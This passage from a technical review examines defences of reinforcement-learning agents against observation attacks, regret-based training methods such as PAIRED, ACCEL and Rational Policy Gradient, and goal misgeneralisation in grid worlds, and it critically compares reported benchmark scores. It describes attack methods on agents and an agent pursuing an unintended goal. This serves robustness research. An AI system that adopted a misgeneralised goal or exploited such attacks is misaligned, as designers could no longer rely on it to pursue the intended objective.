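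Andam and colleagues, an outside group, tried to train the defence for their paper on importance sampling, but left it out of their comparison because it had not converged after 2 million training steps. They point out that it needs two extra networks, one for the error and one to predict rewards in neighbouring states. Belaire and colleagues report training it for 900 episodes on the robot tasks, which is under a million steps at the usual limit of 1,000 per episode. The outside result is discouraging, although the two groups may have used different settings and Andam and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own.

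### How far can C-ACoE be from the real error?

Like CCER, C-ACoE leaves out part of the harm. The previous section introduced the limit that Belaire and colleagues prove for this omission:

| ACoE − C-ACoE | ≤ γ · K · Ξ / (1 − γ)

K is the highest value of any state, and Ξ bounds the total variation distance by which an attack can shift the distribution of the next observation. The formula comes from applying one inequality recursively. Each step leaves out at most γKΞ, and summing the discounted omissions gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

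The limit is very loose. At γ = 0.99, it is smaller than K only if the distance Ξ is below about 0.0101. Even a mild attack with Ξ = 0.05, which leaves 95% of the next observation's distribution intact, makes the limit almost five times K.

Part of the trouble is that total variation distance ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If two positions differ by a millimetre, the distance between them is 1, the same as if they differed by a mile. An appendix therefore offers a second bound using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

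| ACoE − C-ACoE | ≤ γ · L · (ξ + ε) / (1 − γ)

This version requires the environment to meet two conditions. The policy's value must change at a rate of at most L as the state changes, and taking the same action in two neighbouring states must lead to next-state distributions at most ξ apart.

If neighbouring states stay about as close as they began, so that ξ = ε, the bound is 198 · L · ε at γ = 0.99, where L · ε is the most the value can change within the budget. For the bound to fall below 100, the highest value possible with rewards between 0 and 1, that change must be less than about 0.5. A simulated robot standing safely on both legs may satisfy this, but a car one sensor error away from a collision does not, and neither does a robot whose next step depends on whether its foot has touched the ground. Belaire and colleagues accept that an adversary can exploit systems without these properties.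 The theorem therefore gives its strongest guarantee where a small perturbation could do little harm anyway.

### Choosing a policy during deployment

In Protected, Liu and colleagues want the agent to find out what kind of attack it faces. They argue that a single policy trained for the worst case loses too much performance when the attack is weak or absent. They expect such cases to be common, because an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, and learning a near-optimal attack is difficult.

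Liu and colleagues measure regret over many episodes against the best single policy in hindsight. They prove that an agent choosing from all possible policies cannot in general keep this regret low. In their proof, the attacker shows the agent the same meaningless observation at every step, and only one sequence of actions earns the reward. The agent has to guess that sequence, and with two actions and 20 steps there are about a million possibilities. They add that this attacker has to make states with very different dynamics and rewards look alike, so such cases may not arise when the attacker's budget is small and the environment is smooth.

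The practical answer is to choose from a short list. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy at random according to a set of weights. After the episode it updates the weights with EXP3, a standard rule for problems in which only the chosen option's payoff is visible:

weight of π ∝ exp( η · sum of estimated returns of π )

The estimated return is the actual return divided by the probability of choosing that policy, and it is zero for policies the agent did not choose. The division compensates for some policies being tried less often. Suppose five policies start with equal weights of 0.2, and the one the agent draws returns 0.6. Its estimated return is 3, and with η = 0.1 its weight rises to 0.25. The agent updates only the weights and doesn't retrain any network.

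For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, K policies and T episodes, the expected regret per episode relative to the best policy on the list is at most

2H · √( K · ln K / T )

With five policies and 800 episodes, this limit is 20% of the highest possible return. Below 33 episodes, it guarantees nothing because it exceeds the most return the agent could lose. The rule did better than this in experiments. Liu and colleagues report that it identified the best policy within 800 episodes against several fixed attackers.

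### Building the list

The strength of the guarantee depends on the policies on the list. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker, so adding it to the list gains nothing. In the road example, suppose one attacker hides a car on every drive and another never does. Stop is dominated because Slow earns more against both. Fast and Slow include the best choice against each of these attackers, but Moderate belongs on the list too, because it averages 5 against an attacker who hides a car on six drives out of ten, while Fast and Slow each average 4.

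Training builds the list one policy at a time. Each new policy learns together with an attacker that looks for the situation in which the new policy beats the best existing policy by the most, rather than trying to minimise the agent's return. The list is complete when no situation gives a new policy more than a small margin.

In some problems the list would have to be enormous. The proof uses an environment like the earlier example with left and right, where an attacker can swap two states, and repeats it for H steps. Any list with fewer than 2^H policies then falls short of the best response to some attacker by at least a quarter of one reward. Since an agent can earn up to H rewards in an episode, the theorem doesn't rule out a short list that still performs well.

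A short list of policies was enough on the robot tasks. Liu and colleagues mostly used five, and on Ant, a four-legged robot, increasing the number from three to seven raised the return under the PA-AD attack only from 4,303 to 4,338. They report a running time about twice that of PA-ATLA or WocaR.

They also tested whether the ability to switch explained all of the improvement. When they let EXP3 choose among existing ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR agents, the return under PA-AD rose only slightly above WocaR's on three of the four tasks, and by 436 on Walker2d. Protected's own list of policies did better on every task. Switching seems to help most when training has made the policies different from one another.

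### Is it acceptable to learn from whole episodes?

Belaire and colleagues say that adapting to an attacker between episodes is too late, at least for the applications that motivate this research, because a self-driving car can't adapt after a catastrophe. They also object that Protected waits until an episode ends before it changes anything, although observations arrive at every step. Their tables print Protected's scores in grey and leave them out when marking the best result.

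Protected makes sense when one bad episode is tolerable. A warehouse robot that drops a box, or a program that loses a game, can try a different policy next time. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers that switch on and off. On Ant, Protected earned a higher average return than WocaR and PA-ATLA when the attack switched on and off in periods of 100 to 1,000 episodes, and when it could switch at random every 50 episodes. But Protected cannot learn in time to counter an attacker that strikes once, in the middle of a single drive.

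EXP3 also needs the true return after each episode, a requirement that neither group discusses. A simulator provides this directly, but a deployed agent may have to calculate it from sensors that the attacker controls. A falsely high return would then teach the agent to keep a bad policy.

Belaire and colleagues measured how much Protected relies on adaptation by limiting it to 1 and 10 episodes. Against PA-AD, the average returns were:

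| Task | Protected, 1 episode | Protected, 10 episodes | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 4,480 | 5,520 | 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 3,103 | 4,186 | 3,205 |

With one episode, Protected does worse than A3B on every task, and with ten it does better on every task, though the margin on HalfCheetah is negligible. Against MAD, the ten-episode version did better on HalfCheetah and Ant, and A3B did better on Hopper and Walker2d. These results make the objection to 800 episodes of trial and error much weaker, but they don't answer the objection to even one bad episode.

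The one-episode test is also harsh. EXP3 begins with equal weights, so if the test followed the published algorithm, the agent picked a policy at random from a list of specialists. A designer who knew that the agent could not adapt would instead deploy the policy with the best worst-case return.

A second test gave Protected only the current observation, with no memory of earlier ones. Compared with the one-episode test, its return without an attack fell from 3,573 to 2,451 on Hopper and from 5,019 to 3,509 on Walker2d. Belaire and colleagues conclude that the history works as a belief about the attacker and is essential to the method. However, Liu and colleagues report that only their agents for Ant and HalfCheetah had a recurrent network. Those for Hopper and Walker2d had no memory to remove, so unless the test used a different design, something other than the loss of memory must have caused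 the drop.

Without history, Protected scores 3,997 on Ant with no attack and 2,331 under MAD. The same two numbers, with the same standard deviations, also appear as HalfCheetah results for the version with history, where 2,331 is in the one-episode column above. At least one set is probably a copying error.

When Belaire and colleagues gave A3B a memory of two observations, its return on HalfCheetah under MAD rose only from 4,986 to 5,002. Two observations are very few for recognising an attacker, so this result does not show whether a longer memory would help. The computation grows quickly with memory length, because the trainer has to weigh every combination of candidate states, and ten candidates at each of two steps already make 100 pairs.

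## How is regret used to find the situations a policy handles badly?

The attacker that builds Protected's list of policies looks for the situation in which a new policy outperforms the existing ones by the most, so it maximises a form of regret. Other methods use the same kind of search to choose an agent's training conditions, such as a maze's layout or a partner's behaviour. They measure regret against the best policy for each situation, or against a second agent used in place of that policy, rather than by RAD's value gap.

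### Why the adversary should not simply minimise return

Suppose an adversary designs mazes for an agent that earns 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. An adversary that minimises the agent's return can wall off the exit. Every policy then earns 0, so the agent learns nothing from the maze, and the adversary gains nothing by designing a different one. In the road example, the invisible ice had a similar effect on maximin.

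*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with PAIRED, a method that trains three networks. The protagonist is the agent to be made robust, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same mazes, and the adversary designs the mazes. The adversary and antagonist are both trained to increase the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, while the protagonist is trained to reduce it. A maze with no way out scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that both agents solve scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the adversary gains only from a maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze too, the adversary has to find a harder one, so the mazes become more complex during training.

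Dennis and colleagues report that PAIRED agents learned more complex behaviour than agents trained on random environments or by two methods that minimise return, and that they performed better in unfamiliar environments. The method still depends on a good antagonist. A maze that neither agent can solve yet has a regret of 0, just as an impossible maze does, so the adversary does not favour it.

### Replaying the hardest levels

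Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, do without the antagonist and the trained designer. Their method, robust prioritised level replay (robust PLR), takes situations, or "levels", from a random generator and keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer. Each round of training does one of two things:

1. It generates new levels, runs the agent on them and estimates the agent's regret. High-regret levels go into the buffer, but the agent's network does not change.
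2. It draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates.

The original version of PLR trained the agent on new levels as well as replayed ones, so that no runs were wasted. But training on new levels rewards good average performance on whatever the generator produces, which is a different goal from low regret. Jiang and colleagues show that if the agent trains only on replayed levels, the policy it reaches at equilibrium is a minimax regret policy.

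ACCEL, from Parker-Holder and colleagues' *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random edits to levels the agent has just trained on and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. If the generator produces a useful level once in 10,000 attempts, robust PLR needs about 10,000 attempts on average to find each one, whereas ACCEL can edit one useful level into many. ACCEL trains a single agent and runs on one desktop graphics card.

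All three methods have similar theoretical support. At a Nash equilibrium, neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, and the agent follows a minimax regret policy. But training may never reach an equilibrium, because networks that learn against each other can cycle, as they can in ATLA's alternating training. The result for the replay methods also assumes that the regret estimates are accurate, and none of the guarantees covers situations the adversary cannot produce. An adversary that finds levels with somewhat less than the maximum regret is less of a problem, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the bound on the agent's regret then loosens only in proportion.

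### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. In one of the grid worlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built to study it, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. The goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to different behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else.

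Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes and returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore produce this mouse, which will fail in most mazes if the cheese is usually outside the corner after deployment.

For a corner-seeking mouse, those rare mazes have the highest regret, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum earns within ε of the best possible return on every mixture of levels. Their main theorem assumes that the mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could act optimally in every maze. The smallest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every maze.

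An adversary that minimises return may not correct the corner-seeking mouse. If some mazes have no route to the cheese, the adversary will choose those, and both that mouse and a cheese-seeking one will earn 0. Their worst-case returns are equal, so maximin training does not favour the cheese-seeking mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that such training can lead an agent to learn the wrong goal.

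Their experiments compared robust PLR and ACCEL with domain randomisation, which trains on a fixed random mixture of levels. They varied the share of levels with conflicting goals from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each agent on 256 such levels. To learn the intended goal, domain randomisation needed a share of about 10% in two of the three grid worlds and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, where domain randomisation needed 10%, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. When a graph algorithm supplied the exact best return for each level, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

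When the share of conflicting levels is zero, robust PLR has none to replay. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments, because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a conflicting one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that did, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even when it started with no conflicting levels. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn. But the generator or the edits must be able to produce levels that expose that goal, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

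### When the estimate measures something else

Few tasks have an algorithm that computes the best possible return, so the replay methods have to estimate regret. One estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested uses

(highest return ever achieved in the level) − (current average return in the level)

This estimate can be too low or too high. If the agent has never solved a solvable maze, its highest and average returns are both 0, so the estimate is 0, although the true regret is 1. If a level gives a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does, the highest return soon reaches 1 while the average stays near 0.5. The estimate is then about 0.5, but the true regret is 0, and the level may stay in the buffer although the agent can learn nothing from it.

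The first kind of error probably explains the worst result for regret in these experiments. In the third grid world, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it can use. With so few chests, the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, so the estimator understates the highest possible return. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the biased estimates harmed ACCEL more than robust PLR because ACCEL has more freedom to edit levels.

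*No Regrets* (Rutherford et al., 2024) objects more broadly that the usual estimates can track something other than regret. One reply is to estimate regret better, for instance by training a separate network to find the best return, as PAIRED does, or by using a value network's predictions. *No Regrets* instead selects levels by learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. This excludes impossible levels without needing to know the best return. However, it also gives a low score to solvable levels that the agent always fails, such as levels with the cheese outside the corner when the mouse never looks for it there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation.

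### When regret cannot fall any further

Even with accurate regret estimates, training can stall when the agent cannot improve on the levels with the highest regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem.

In the road example, even the best mixture of Fast and Moderate has a maximum expected regret of 1.6. Suppose the agent also has to park, a task it recognises at once but performs badly, with a regret of 1. An adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing the road because the regret there is higher, so the agent never practises parking, even though its policy already satisfies the minimax regret criterion.

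Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. After the first equilibrium, a new adversary chooses only from levels that no earlier adversary used, and the agent reduces its regret there without changing its regret on the earlier levels. This repeats until the adversaries have covered every level. In the example, the second stage would teach the car to park. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage preserves the original guarantee and improves the worst case on the remaining levels. The proof starts from an exact equilibrium, so it has the same practical weakness as the guarantees for PAIRED and the replay methods.

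Observation attacks make this problem more likely because they deliberately hide the true state. The mouse could see its whole maze, so it had no unavoidable regret. When the agent cannot see everything, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee loosens by the regret that even the best single policy would have. An adversary that chose observation attacks by their regret could therefore spend much of the training on ambiguities the agent cannot resolve.

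### Mapping the weaknesses of a football team

Regret can also help test an agent after training. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, a method for finding many different situations in which trained agents make strategic mistakes. The paper applies it to TiZero, which learned to play simulated football with eleven separately controlled players on each side.

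MADRID uses a quality-diversity algorithm, an evolutionary search that keeps the best example of each kind instead of a single winner. Samvelyan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the football version, which divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. It also uses several reference policies as benchmarks, each playing the same role as PAIRED's antagonist. For each pair of cell and reference policy, an archive stores the situation with the highest regret found so far. At each step, the search takes a stored situation, changes it at random and calculates TiZero's regret compared with the reference policy. If the new situation has higher regret than the stored one, it replaces it.

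The search exposed weaknesses in finishing and in handling the offside rule. Samvelyan repeated it with three random seeds. Because each cell has its own entry, one very bad situation near the goal cannot displace a lesser mistake in midfield. A search for the lowest return would have been less useful, since it would tend to find positions where the other side is about to score and no team could do much to stop it. When a reference policy does better than TiZero from the same position, better play was possible. But low regret in a cell is weaker evidence that TiZero plays well there, because the reference policies may make the same mistakes.

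MADRID uses existing reference policies, unlike the attacks in which an opponent learned to beat a Go program. The thesis also covers MAESTRO, a training method for two-player games that keeps a separate buffer of high-regret levels for each opponent. On 16 random levels, Samvelyan found that the pair of opponent and level with the highest regret could differ from the pair made by combining the opponent and the level that each had the highest average regret on its own. This is a reason to search for levels and opponents together.

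### Partners who sabotage the game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent that tries to lower the victim's return is playing well. In a cooperative game, an adversary can lower the victim's return by refusing to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the victim gets −1 whatever it does if its partner plays the move E. An adversary that minimises the victim's return always plays E, so the victim learns nothing useful.

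Regret alone does not solve this problem. In PAIRED's mazes, the protagonist and antagonist face the same walls. But an adversary that plays as a partner can cooperate with the antagonist and sabotage the game with the protagonist, which makes regret high even if the protagonist has done nothing wrong.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one policy its partner might have. No rational partner plays E. If the victim always plays A, the adversary may still play D, because D is the best response to B. The victim can learn from this to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it an expected reward of 0.5 against any rational partner.

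To enforce the requirement, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to earn a high reward with its manipulator. The manipulator pursues the hostile objective, but can do so only by changing what the adversary learns. It calculates how its behaviour will alter the adversary's next updates and adjusts that behaviour to make the adversary a worse partner for the victim. This requires higher-order gradients, which take a lot of computation.

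Lauffer and colleagues ran the test in STORM, a game in which two agents each collect red or green coins and earn a reward if their colours match. In the version they used, the agents could not see each other's position. The researchers attacked each trained victim in two ways, one that minimised the victim's reward and one that maximised the victim's regret compared with a second agent. RPG kept both attackers rational.

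| How the victim was trained | Reward at end of training | Under the reward-minimising attack | Under the regret-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Without RPG, adversarial training and PAIRED both failed because the partner sabotaged the game. With RPG, PAIRED produced the victim with the highest reward under the regret attack, and this victim lost only 0.05 of the self-play agent's reward during training. It may have benefited from training on the same objective that the attack uses. But adversarial training with RPG, which does not use regret, also raised the reward under attack from 0.16 to 0.72, so most of the improvement over self-play does not require regret.

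An attack that minimises reward should do at least as much damage as one that maximises regret, because both choose from the same rational partners. But in the self-play row, the agent scored 0.96 under the reward-minimising attack and 0.16 under the regret-maximising one. The reward-minimising attack must have missed a much worse partner, and an evaluator who ran only that attack would have called the self-play agent robust. Maximising regret may have made the search easier, since the second agent's success points towards strategies that work for someone else.

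That attack can be effective in other games. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, it found a rational partner with whom a self-play agent earned 4.6, compared with 240 with a copy of itself. The agent had learned to move clockwise round the kitchen, and the new partner moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other.

### A fixed attacker and a fixed benchmark

In PAIRED and the replay methods, regret decides which situations the agent trains on. If something else has already decided that, regret may add very little. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, train a planner for self-driving cars against traffic in which one or two vehicles behave aggressively. These vehicles first learn to lower the return of a reference planner, and the trainer then freezes them. For each attack b, the method calculates the regret of the new planner π compared with the reference:

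Δ_b(π) = J_b(π_ref) − J_b(π)

Since the reference planner and the attack are both frozen, J_b(π_ref) is a constant and has no gradient. It follows that

∇Δ_b(π) = −∇J_b(π)

Reducing regret by gradient descent therefore changes the planner in the same direction as increasing its return under that attack, so the benchmark cannot make the goal less cautious or more ambitious.

Subtracting the benchmark can still reduce how much the scores vary between traffic scenes, because some scenes are hard for any planner. The variance falls only if

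2 · Cov( J_b(π), J_b(π_ref) ) ≥ Var( J_b(π_ref) )

If the two planners' returns vary equally from scene to scene, this requires their returns to have a correlation of at least one half. Nie and colleagues keep the new planner close to the reference, which makes a high correlation likely.

The equivalence holds for one attack at a time, but their method combines two, one by a single vehicle and one by a pair, and gives extra weight to whichever has the higher regret. If a pair attack has a probability of 10% and the method concentrates on the worst 20% of outcomes, the pair attack gets half the weight when it is the worse of the two. Regret affects the overall goal through these weights, because the attack with the higher regret is not always the one with the lower return. Suppose the new planner earns 5 under the single attack, where the reference earns 8, and both earn 3 under the pair attack.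 The pair attack leads to the lower return, but the single attack has the higher regret, 3 compared with 0, so it gets the extra weight.

Nie and colleagues argue that using raw returns would overemphasise scenes that are hard for every planner. In their published objective, however, the weights on the two attacks sum to 1 within each scene, so no scene can gain weight over another. Regret can therefore correct only for a difference in difficulty between the two attacks in the same scene.

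The extra weight on bad outcomes appears to account for most of the improvement. On a hard set of scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving, the planner scored 77.45 before this training and 80.05 after it. Two versions trained without the extra weight scored 76.80 and 77.40, so neither improved on the original score. Nie and colleagues don't report a version that applies the same weighting to raw returns, so the experiment can't show whether regret contributed anything.

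Freezing the attackers had a clearer benefit, because training them in alternation with the planner took 2.35 times as much computation, scored 78.30 and failed in one of three runs.

### Limiting the strength of the attack

An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by proposing a hopeless situation, but it may still propose one. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) rules out such situations directly. In its example, an attacker can corrupt nearly everything an agent observes on open ground and the agent can still recover, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing almost impossible. A fixed attack strength is therefore too weak in some places or too strong in others.

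An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · ( Q_nominal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) )

Q_nominal is the best achievable value without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest attack allowed. If Q_nominal is 10, Q_worst is 0 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 6 achievable. The attacker tries to do as much harm as it can within this limit.

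The right-hand side is a weighted average of the nominal and worst-case values, much like the objective in the discussion of the value gap, whose caution weight β corresponds to 1 − α. If the attacks come close to the limit, an agent switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case value exceeds α / (1 − α) times the loss in nominal value. This factor is 1.5 at α = 0.6. Moderate earns 2 less than Fast on a clear road and 3 more with a car ahead, so the two actions tie at this setting.

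With neural networks, nobody knows what return the best adapted policy would get, so Schott and colleagues use a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it during training. Another network predicts the copy's return at each attack strength, and the training procedure finds the strongest attack that keeps this prediction above the limit. It then samples mostly weaker attacks than that, and occasionally stronger ones. A poor copy can give a wrong estimate of how much reward is still attainable, just as a poor antagonist can make PAIRED miss a solvable maze.

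Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with observation attacks. They started with an agent that could already run and trained it for 30 million more steps, using three random seeds. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the agent trained at α = 0.6 earned more reward at every strength tested and with no attack.

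The comparison covers only one task, and the main results use a gradient attack that works one step at a time, without planning ahead. Schott and colleagues report similar results for other attack methods, but leave attacks on the environment's dynamics to future work. Their bridge would be a good place to test such attacks, because the agent can protect itself there by taking a different route.

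## How are the gains measured, and how large are they?

Belaire and colleagues published scores for RAD in 2024 and for A2B and A3B, the two versions of their belief-based defence, in 2025. In both papers, the new defences keep more of their return under attack than earlier ones on most tasks. The margin ranges from zero to several times the earlier defence's score, and part of it comes from how the tests were set up.

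### The tasks

The first set of tasks uses simulated robots from MuJoCo. Each robot observes the state of its body, issues continuous motor commands, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. The RAD paper uses Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the later paper adds Ant.

The second set consists of the Atari games Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. In each, the agent sees the screen, picks from a short list of joystick actions, and earns the game's points.

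The third set is a driving simulator with a straight multi-lane highway (highway-fast-v0), a highway with a merging on-ramp (merge-v0), a roundabout and an intersection. The agent observes the coordinates, speeds and headings of its own car and nearby cars. Its goal is to spend as much time as possible in the fast lane without a collision.

Scores from different tasks have no common scale. A good run scores about 25 in the highway task and over 40,000 in RoadRunner. Belaire and colleagues conclude that RAD-PPO performs best "on average" over all their experiments, but this average means little unless they rescaled the scores first.

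### How the attacks were run

For the RAD paper, Belaire and colleagues ran each test for 500 episodes, 10 for each of 50 random seeds. They used PGD attacks with a budget of 3/255 on the driving tasks and 5/255 elsewhere. On the robots they also used Maximal Action Difference (MAD) attacks with ε = 0.15, the level at which they began to see defended agents' returns change.

In the games and driving tasks, a learned attacker called the "worst-case policy" replaces MAD. It is a small DQN that picks one perturbation from a list to minimise the victim's return. In the driving tasks, it slightly shifts the apparent position of a nearby car. In the games, it shifts the whole picture up or down by several pixels. This doesn't fit the usual definition of a perturbation budget, because moving a bright ball even a short distance across a dark background changes some pixels almost completely.

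This attacker is weaker than its name suggests, partly because it trains for only 10,000 frames. That is three or four games, since Belaire and colleagues count 3 million frames for 1,000 Atari episodes. They justify the short training by saying that the attacker's problem is rather simple. The training is long enough for the attacker to cut an undefended DQN agent's RoadRunner score from 43,380 to 1,193. But an attacker may need far longer to find a subtle weakness in a defended agent than an obvious one in an undefended agent.

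The attacker is also limited to every second step in the driving tasks and every fifth step in the games. The starting point shifts between episodes, so every step is attacked in some episode. Belaire and colleagues say this is meant to reduce the rate of critical failures, which they consider unhelpful for evaluation. If every agent crashed at once, the test could not distinguish between them. However, the pauses also give an agent one or more steps with a correct observation to recover from each mistake. And because the attacker could act at every step during training, its strategy may not suit less frequent attacks.

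In the later paper, Belaire and colleagues use a different protocol, averaging results over five policies trained from different random starts, with 50 test episodes each. The attacks are 10-step PGD with ε = 0.1 and MAD with ε = 0.15. Training several policies matters because two runs of the same algorithm can produce agents that differ greatly in robustness, and testing a single agent cannot show this, however many episodes are run.

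### Scores on the robots

The table gives average returns without an attack and under MAD at ε = 0.15. RAD-CHT is the version of RAD that trains against several levels of attacker.

| Defence (year of the score) | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, MAD | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, MAD | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, PPO (2024) | 2,741 | 970 | 5,566 | 1,483 | 3,635 | 680 |
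| RADIAL (2024) | 3,737 | 2,401 | 4,724 | 4,008 | 5,251 | 3,895 |
| WocaR (2024) | 3,136 | 1,510 | 3,993 | 3,530 | 4,594 | 3,928 |
| RAD-PPO (2024) | 3,473 | 2,783 | 4,426 | 4,240 | 4,743 | 3,922 |
| RAD-CHT (2024) | 3,506 | 2,910 | 4,230 | 4,180 | 4,790 | 4,228 |
| A3B (2025) | 3,766 | 3,370 | 5,538 | 4,986 | 5,341 | 5,025 |

Under attack, every defended agent scores far higher than an undefended one, and the differences between defences are smaller. On Hopper, RAD-PPO scores 2,783, which is 16% above RADIAL's 2,401 and 84% above WocaR's 1,510. On Walker2d, the three scores are within 33 points of each other, far less than WocaR's standard deviation of 1,305.

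RADIAL also has a higher return than RAD-PPO on all three robots without an attack, so which one is preferable depends on how often attacks happen. On Hopper, RAD-PPO's return is 382 higher than RADIAL's under MAD and 264 lower without an attack, so its average return is higher only if more than 41% of episodes are under attack. This threshold is 56% on HalfCheetah and 95% on Walker2d. A designer who cares mainly about the worst case would still choose RAD-PPO on Hopper, but RADIAL is the better choice on Walker2d under almost any assumption, at least against MAD. Under PGD the pattern reverses, with RAD-PPO leading RADIAL by 656 on Walker2d and by only 40 on Hopper.

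A3B scores higher than RADIAL in all six columns, so this trade-off does not arise between them. Its lead over RAD-PPO under MAD is 587 on Hopper, 746 on HalfCheetah and 1,103 on Walker2d. On Hopper the standard deviations are 275 and 325. Even if each came from only five independent policies, the gap would be about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between the two papers' baselines are a bigger concern.

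### Scores on the road and in RoadRunner

| Defence (year of the score) | Highway, no attack | Highway, worst-case policy | Highway, PGD 3/255 | RoadRunner, no attack | RoadRunner, worst-case policy | RoadRunner, PGD 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, DQN (2024) | 24.9 | 3.7 | 15.7 | 43,380 | 1,193 | 3,940 |
| None, PPO (2024) | 22.8 | 13.6 | 15.2 | 42,970 | 18,309 | 10,003 |
| RADIAL (2024) | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 44,501 | 23,119 | 24,300 |
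| WocaR (2024) | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 44,156 | 25,570 | 12,750 |
| RAD-DRN (2024) | 24.9 | 22.7 | 18.8 | 42,900 | 29,090 | 27,150 |
| RAD-PPO (2024) | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 42,805 | 33,960 | 33,990 |
| RAD-CHT (2024) | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.5 | – | – | – |
| A3B (2025), attacks labelled MAD 0.15 and PGD 0.1 | 23.8 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 44,290 | 41,001 | 42,645 |

The regret-based defences achieve their most impressive result in the highway environment. Under the worst-case policy, RADIAL keeps less than a tenth of its score and WocaR less than a third, while all three versions of RAD keep at least 90%.

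Part of the difference comes from the underlying learning algorithm. For tasks with few possible actions, Belaire and colleagues used the DQN versions of RADIAL and WocaR. Under the worst-case policy, PPO with no defence scores 13.6 on the highway and 18,309 in RoadRunner, while DQN with no defence scores 3.7 and 1,193. RAD-PPO starts with that advantage, so the fairer comparison is with RAD-DRN, which also builds on DQN. In RoadRunner, using RAD-DRN instead cuts the lead over WocaR from 8,390 points to 3,520, or from 33% to 14%. On the highway, the change makes no difference because RAD-DRN is the best of the three under this attack.

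Oddly, both rival defences score below an undefended PPO agent on the highway task, and RADIAL scores below even the undefended DQN. Both defences protect agents well in robotics tasks and games, but they may not suit driving, or they may have needed more tuning for it.

The results are less favourable in the other driving tasks. In the roundabout, the worst-case policy attack lowers an undefended DQN's score only from 9.55 to 8.97, although it nearly halves RADIAL's, from 10.29 to 5.33. CARRL, the simple maximin defence, scores highest under that attack, at 9.75, compared with 9.33 for the best version of RAD. On merge-v0, CARRL scores 12.02 under PGD, higher than both RAD-DRN and RAD-PPO. Belaire and colleagues' own scores therefore contradict their statement that all three of their methods outperform all other robust approaches in every driving task.

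Some of the standard deviations reported for these tasks are also hard to interpret. RADIAL's score in the roundabout under the worst-case policy is 5.33, with a standard deviation of 7 × 10⁻³¹. A value that small is rounding error, so every run must have produced the same score. If traffic and attacks played out identically each time, the 500 episodes provide no more information than a single episode would.

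### The timed attack

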